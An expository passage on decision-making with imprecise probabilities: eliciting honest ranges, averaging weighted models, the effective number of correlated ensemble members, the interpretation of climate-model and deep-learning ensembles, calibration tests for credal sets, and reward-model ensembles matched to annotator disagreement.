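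No one can pay a forecaster in that way with ordinary money, since the smallest difference in one penalty would have to outweigh any difference in the other. The method also works only for forecasters who consider the worst case, even if only as a second step after applying E-admissibility. A forecaster who used E-admissibility alone could report any lower end from 0.28 to 0.70.

Singh and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which a client pays the forecaster a share of the profit from acting on the forecast. If the client weights the two ends of the range equally, the honest range 0.28 to 0.70 leads to the same decision as a precise 0.49, so the forecaster has no reason to report the range. If the client instead draws the weights at random after receiving the report, only the honest range gives the right average for every possible draw. Reporting that range is then strictly best, provided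 that different probabilities always call for different actions. The forecaster must also judge each report by the client's weights, and so give up the indecision that the range was meant to express.

The encyclopedia reports another reply, from Ben Levinstein, that the difficulty affects only people whose belief is definitely a range, not those whose belief is indeterminate. That would protect Levi's interpretation more than the others. None of the replies provides a score that rewards honest ranges as the Brier score rewards honest precise forecasts, so anyone who collects ranges from experts has to rely partly on their honesty.

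### Weights reduce the set to one model

Suppose now that each model f has a probability μ(f) of being correct. If the agent maximises expected value, then

Σ μ(f) V(x, f) = V(x, f*), where f* = Σ μ(f) f.

The agent therefore acts exactly as if it had the single averaged model f*. With equal weights on p = 0.28 and p = 0.70, the average is 0.49, and option 3 is best, with an expected value of 2.49.

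The weights do not have to be precise to settle the choice. If w is the weight on 0.70, the averaged probability is 0.28 + 0.42w, and option 3 is best for every w between about 0.29 and 0.92. A range of weights gives a new, narrower set of models. If an agent is sure only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, p ranges from about 0.45 to 0.53, and belief dominance leaves only option 3.

If every model has a precise positive weight, no dominated option can have the highest weighted average, so removing dominated options first cannot improve the choice. It can still save computing time or help explain the choice.

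*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, cites a version of this result by David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen. In their version, when the probabilities in a diagnostic network are uncertain, a program processing a single patient's case should use the mean of each probability and ignore the uncertainty.

The spread still matters for learning. Under equal weights on 0.28 and 0.70, the probability of two heads in a row is

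(0.28² + 0.70²)/2 ≈ 0.284,

compared with 0.240 for a coin whose probability of heads is known to be 0.49. After one head, the weight on 0.70 rises to about 0.71 and the probability of another head to 0.58. The agent still has one model, but it is a model of whole sequences of tosses. Averaging has to be done at that level, for the same reason that averaging the transition probabilities of two worlds produced a third world with nothing to learn.

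An agent can use weights without this collapse if it departs from expected value, as smooth ambiguity aversion does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a theory might compete with credal sets, but would depart just as much from orthodox probability.

Defenders of weights can ask why the agent should stop at a set. If the evidence is too poor for a precise p, it is probably too poor for precise limits of 0.28 and 0.70. The agent might then need a set of sets, or probabilities over the possible limits. Williamson calls this regress an "uncertainty escalator" and stops at a single probability. The encyclopedia's practical reply is that an agent should use a set when a single probability would omit something important to the decision, and go no further. Similarly, someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the moon, someone predicting the tides must include it, and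 neither needs to include Venus. This reply justifies using sets for some problems but doesn't show where their limits should lie.

### When does eight out of ten mean 80%?

Most ensembles come without weights, so analysts often give each member equal weight. That is justified if each member was drawn at random with a chance equal to its probability of being the true model. The share of members that favour an option then estimates the probability that the true model favours it. With ten independent draws and a true probability of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

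The same vote should be read differently if the models are more like witnesses, each with its own chance of being right. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts at even odds and every model is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Eight votes for the claim and two against then multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)⁶ ≈ 161, which gives a probability of about 99.4%. If each model is right only 55% of the time, the probability is about 77%. If the eight are copies of one model and the two are copies of another, the vote is effectively one against one and the probability is 50%.

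Converting votes into probabilities therefore requires checking three conditions. The members must come from a population relevant to the question. They must not share errors, unlike the ensemble of reward models that all overrated long answers. And the truth must lie within the range the population covers, because counting votes cannot give weight to a possibility that no member represents.

Partial sharing of errors is more common than outright copying, and it costs more than one might expect. Suppose n models each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

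(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

so they provide as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent models. For ten models with a correlation of 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | 10 models | 100 models | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Training more copies of a similar model soon stops helping. By the same formula, the standard error of an 80% vote among ten models is 13 percentage points if their votes are independent, but about 32 if the votes have a correlation of 0.6 instead.

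Even a good sample of models usually leaves some probability outside its range. Suppose the true value of some quantity behaves like an eleventh draw from the population that produced ten models. It is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so it has a 2/11 chance, or 18%, of falling below all ten models or above all of them. If eight of the models lie above a threshold and the agent still treats the eleven places as equally likely, the probability that the true value is above the threshold is between 8/11 and 9/11, or 73% to 82%. With a sample of this kind, the agent can justify a range close to the 80% found by counting models, but not a single number.

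### What climate models show

Climate research is a good test case because scientists have argued for decades about how to interpret its ensembles. Modelling centres build their own simulations and run them on shared scenarios. The resulting ensemble contains whatever models the centres happened to build, so it is not a random sample from any population. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examined several arguments for trusting a prediction because the models agree on it. She concluded that, for today's models, none shows that the prediction is likely to be true or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it.

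In *The End of Model Democracy?* (2010), Reto Knutti questioned giving every model equal weight. Models differ in quality, and modelling centres borrow code and ideas from one another. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that an ensemble of 24 models contained only about eight independent ones. By the formula above, an average correlation of less than 0.1 would be enough to reduce the effective number of models that much.

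Scientists can also make an ensemble by varying the uncertain settings of one model. David Stainforth and colleagues did this in 2005 with thousands of simulations on volunteers' computers. They found versions that were about as realistic as other models then in use but differed widely in climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide. It ranged from less than 2°C to more than 11°C.

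Counting those versions would not give probabilities, because the count depends on how the scientists space the settings. One setting can be expressed as the speed at which ice falls through clouds or as the time it stays in them, which is roughly the inverse of the speed. Suppose the speed lies between 1 and 4 in some unit. If the scientists space their runs evenly by speed, two thirds of the runs have a speed above 2, but only one third do if they space them evenly by time. Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that the spread of an ensemble shows the minimum width of the uncertainty, since further models could widen the spread.

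Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have proposed reading climate projections as possibilities instead of probabilities. On this view, a projection of 5°C of warming means that current knowledge doesn't exclude 5°C, and the number of models that agree is irrelevant. This suits dominance rules, which need a list of serious possibilities but no weights. But Betz himself points out that every climate model contains assumptions that scientists know to be false, so it is not obvious why its results should count even as possible.

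There is also a serious case for the probabilistic reading. In 2010, James Annan and Julia Hargreaves tested whether the real climate behaved like one more member of an ensemble. If it did, the observed values, when ranked among the models' values, should fall in each position about equally often. The match was fairly good, though the ensemble was slightly too spread out. This is evidence that an ensemble can behave like a sample even if nobody designed it as one. It is weaker evidence about the future, because modelling centres knew the recent climate when they built their models, and warming may expose errors that do not show today.

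Corey Dethier argues in *When Is an Ensemble Like a Sample?* (2022) that critics are wrong to require an ensemble to be a random sample. Statisticians often work with data that nobody drew at random, and they need an accurate statistical account of how the data relate to the quantity of interest. The same is true of ensembles, so whether probabilities from them are trustworthy will vary from case to case. Dethier's standard seems right, but it doesn't generally justify treating the share of models that agree on a result as the probability of that result. An analyst who follows it has to defend assumptions about bias and shared errors for each quantity separately.

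The share of models that predict an outcome can differ from a considered probability of that outcome, as estimates of climate sensitivity show. Mark Zelinka and colleagues compared 27 models from a recent generation in 2020, and ten of them (37%) had a sensitivity above 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also drew on past climates and the observed record, judged in 2021 that sensitivity was likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C. "Likely" in its reports means a probability of at least 66%, so the panel gave a probability of at most 34% to all values outside that range, both low and high.

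### Do neural networks sample a posterior?

Machine learning allows a cleaner test, because developers can train as many networks as they like and check their predictions against the answers. In a deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, developers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the predicted probabilities. If four networks assign a probability of 0.9 to an image showing a cat and a fifth assigns 0.2, the average is 0.76, whereas the share of networks that favor "cat" is 0.8.

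A Bayesian would want the networks to be drawn from the posterior, the probability distribution over possible networks given the prior and the data. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average, because separate training runs reach different regions of good solutions. But how often training runs end in a region depends on their starting points and the paths they take, and this frequency need not match the region's posterior probability. Bobby He and colleagues noted in 2020 that ordinary ensembles trained to minimise squared error have no posterior interpretation, even when the networks are infinitely wide. They restored one by adding a fixed random function to each member during training.

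In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues compared deep ensembles directly with the Bayesian posterior. They used a very computationally intensive sampling method to approximate the posterior closely for networks of moderate size. The ensembles' predictions differed from the posterior's, but less than those of standard variational inference, a common Bayesian approximation that needs less computation. The posterior's predictions were surprisingly poor on corrupted images. So approximating a posterior well does not guarantee good probabilities when new data differ from the training data, since the prior and the network's design may be wrong.

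Checking calibration is a direct test of an ensemble's probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that deep ensembles were among the best calibrated methods when images became blurred or noisy, but the calibration of every method they tried got worse as the corruption increased. An ensemble's 80% can therefore be accurate on familiar data but too confident on unfamiliar data, where an agent most needs to know that the prediction may be wrong.

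### Judging a set of predictions

Credal methods keep the range of the networks' predictions instead of averaging them. The credal wrapper, which Kaizheng Wang, Fabio Cuzzolin and colleagues presented in 2025, takes the lowest and highest probability that any network in the ensemble gives to each class. To get a single probability for each class, it then moves from the lowest value toward the highest, using the same fraction of the range for every class so that the results sum to 1. If three classes have ranges of 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, the fraction is 3/7 and the results are about 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19.

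Wang and colleagues reported that the wrapper was better calibrated on corrupted images than plain averaging. This supports using the wrapper to combine networks, but it does not show that the ranges were right, because the test used only the single distribution that the wrapper produced from those ranges.

Testing the ranges themselves is harder. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If the range for heads is 0.28 to 0.70 on each of 100 tosses, any total from 28 to 70 heads passes. A forecaster who always gives a range of 0 to 1 also passes, as the paper notes.

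The test can also miss gross errors if it pools different kinds of cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for 50 events, all of which happen, and 0.7 to 0.9 for 50 others, none of which happen. The lower ends sum to 40 and the upper ends to 60, and 50 events happened, so the forecasts pass. An analyst has to test groups of similar forecasts separately and report how wide the ranges were.

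Mira Jürgens and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2025, which checks whether some weighted average of an ensemble's predictions is calibrated. The weights can change from one input to another, since different members may be reliable on different inputs. Failing the test is evidence against the whole set, but passing it shows only that good weights exist without identifying them, so an agent may still not know which weights to use.

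Coverage is the share of cases in which a set contains the true distribution. Timo Löhr and colleagues (2025) build their sets from networks whose fit to the training data is close enough to the best network's. Loosening this threshold admits more networks, which makes the set more likely to contain the true distribution but less informative. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a decision about how much caution the agent can tolerate.

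Alireza Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) replace a threshold chosen by judgement with a guarantee. They hold back some cases whose label distributions are known, for example because many people labelled each one, and make their ranges wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those distributions. The label distribution of a new case drawn in the same way will then fall within its range at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee can fail if new cases come from a different source, and coverage may be below 90% for particular kinds of case.

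### Shares of opinion

When many people label each case, the "true distribution" often records how they disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* sets the goal of matching this disagreement with an ensemble of reward models. For a prompt x and two answers y and z, let p*(x, y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y. If the reward models r₁, …, rₖ have weights α₁, …, αₖ, the ensemble's share is the total weight of the models that score y above z. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the squared difference between its share and p* averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of answers.

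Counting members is legitimate here because the target is a population, not an unknown truth. If a developer could draw k annotators at random and copy their preferences exactly, the expected squared gap for any pair would be p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five annotators would keep the typical gap to 10 percentage points or less, however large the population. The paper proves a general result of this kind, although finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be NP-hard.

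In practice the developer sees only pooled votes, so the paper fits its reward models one at a time, each to the error left by the earlier ones. Gains on new prompts tapered off at around six models. The models do not correspond to actual people or groups, because many different populations produce the same votes. For example, people might split evenly on every pair among three answers A, B and C because half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, in which case nobody puts B first. They would also split evenly if all six rankings were equally common, but then a third of people would put B first. Pairwise votes cannot distinguish these populations, much as choices between pairs of options could not distinguish E-admissibility from maximality.

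The data also limit how closely anyone can check the shares. Two of the four datasets averaged four annotators or fewer per comparison. If 70% of the population prefers an answer, the share among four annotators typically differs from 70% by about 23 percentage points. In another dataset the "annotators" were scores from models, so matching them is little evidence about human disagreement.

An ensemble whose probabilities perfectly match the share of annotators who prefer each answer still doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be correct. If 80% of annotators prefer an answer that repeats a popular medical myth, a calibrated ensemble also gives that answer 80%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the answer, and a developer could use such figures to offer a range of answers on matters of taste. To estimate whether the medical claim is true, the developer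 would have to know how reliable the annotators are on such questions and how often they make the same mistake.
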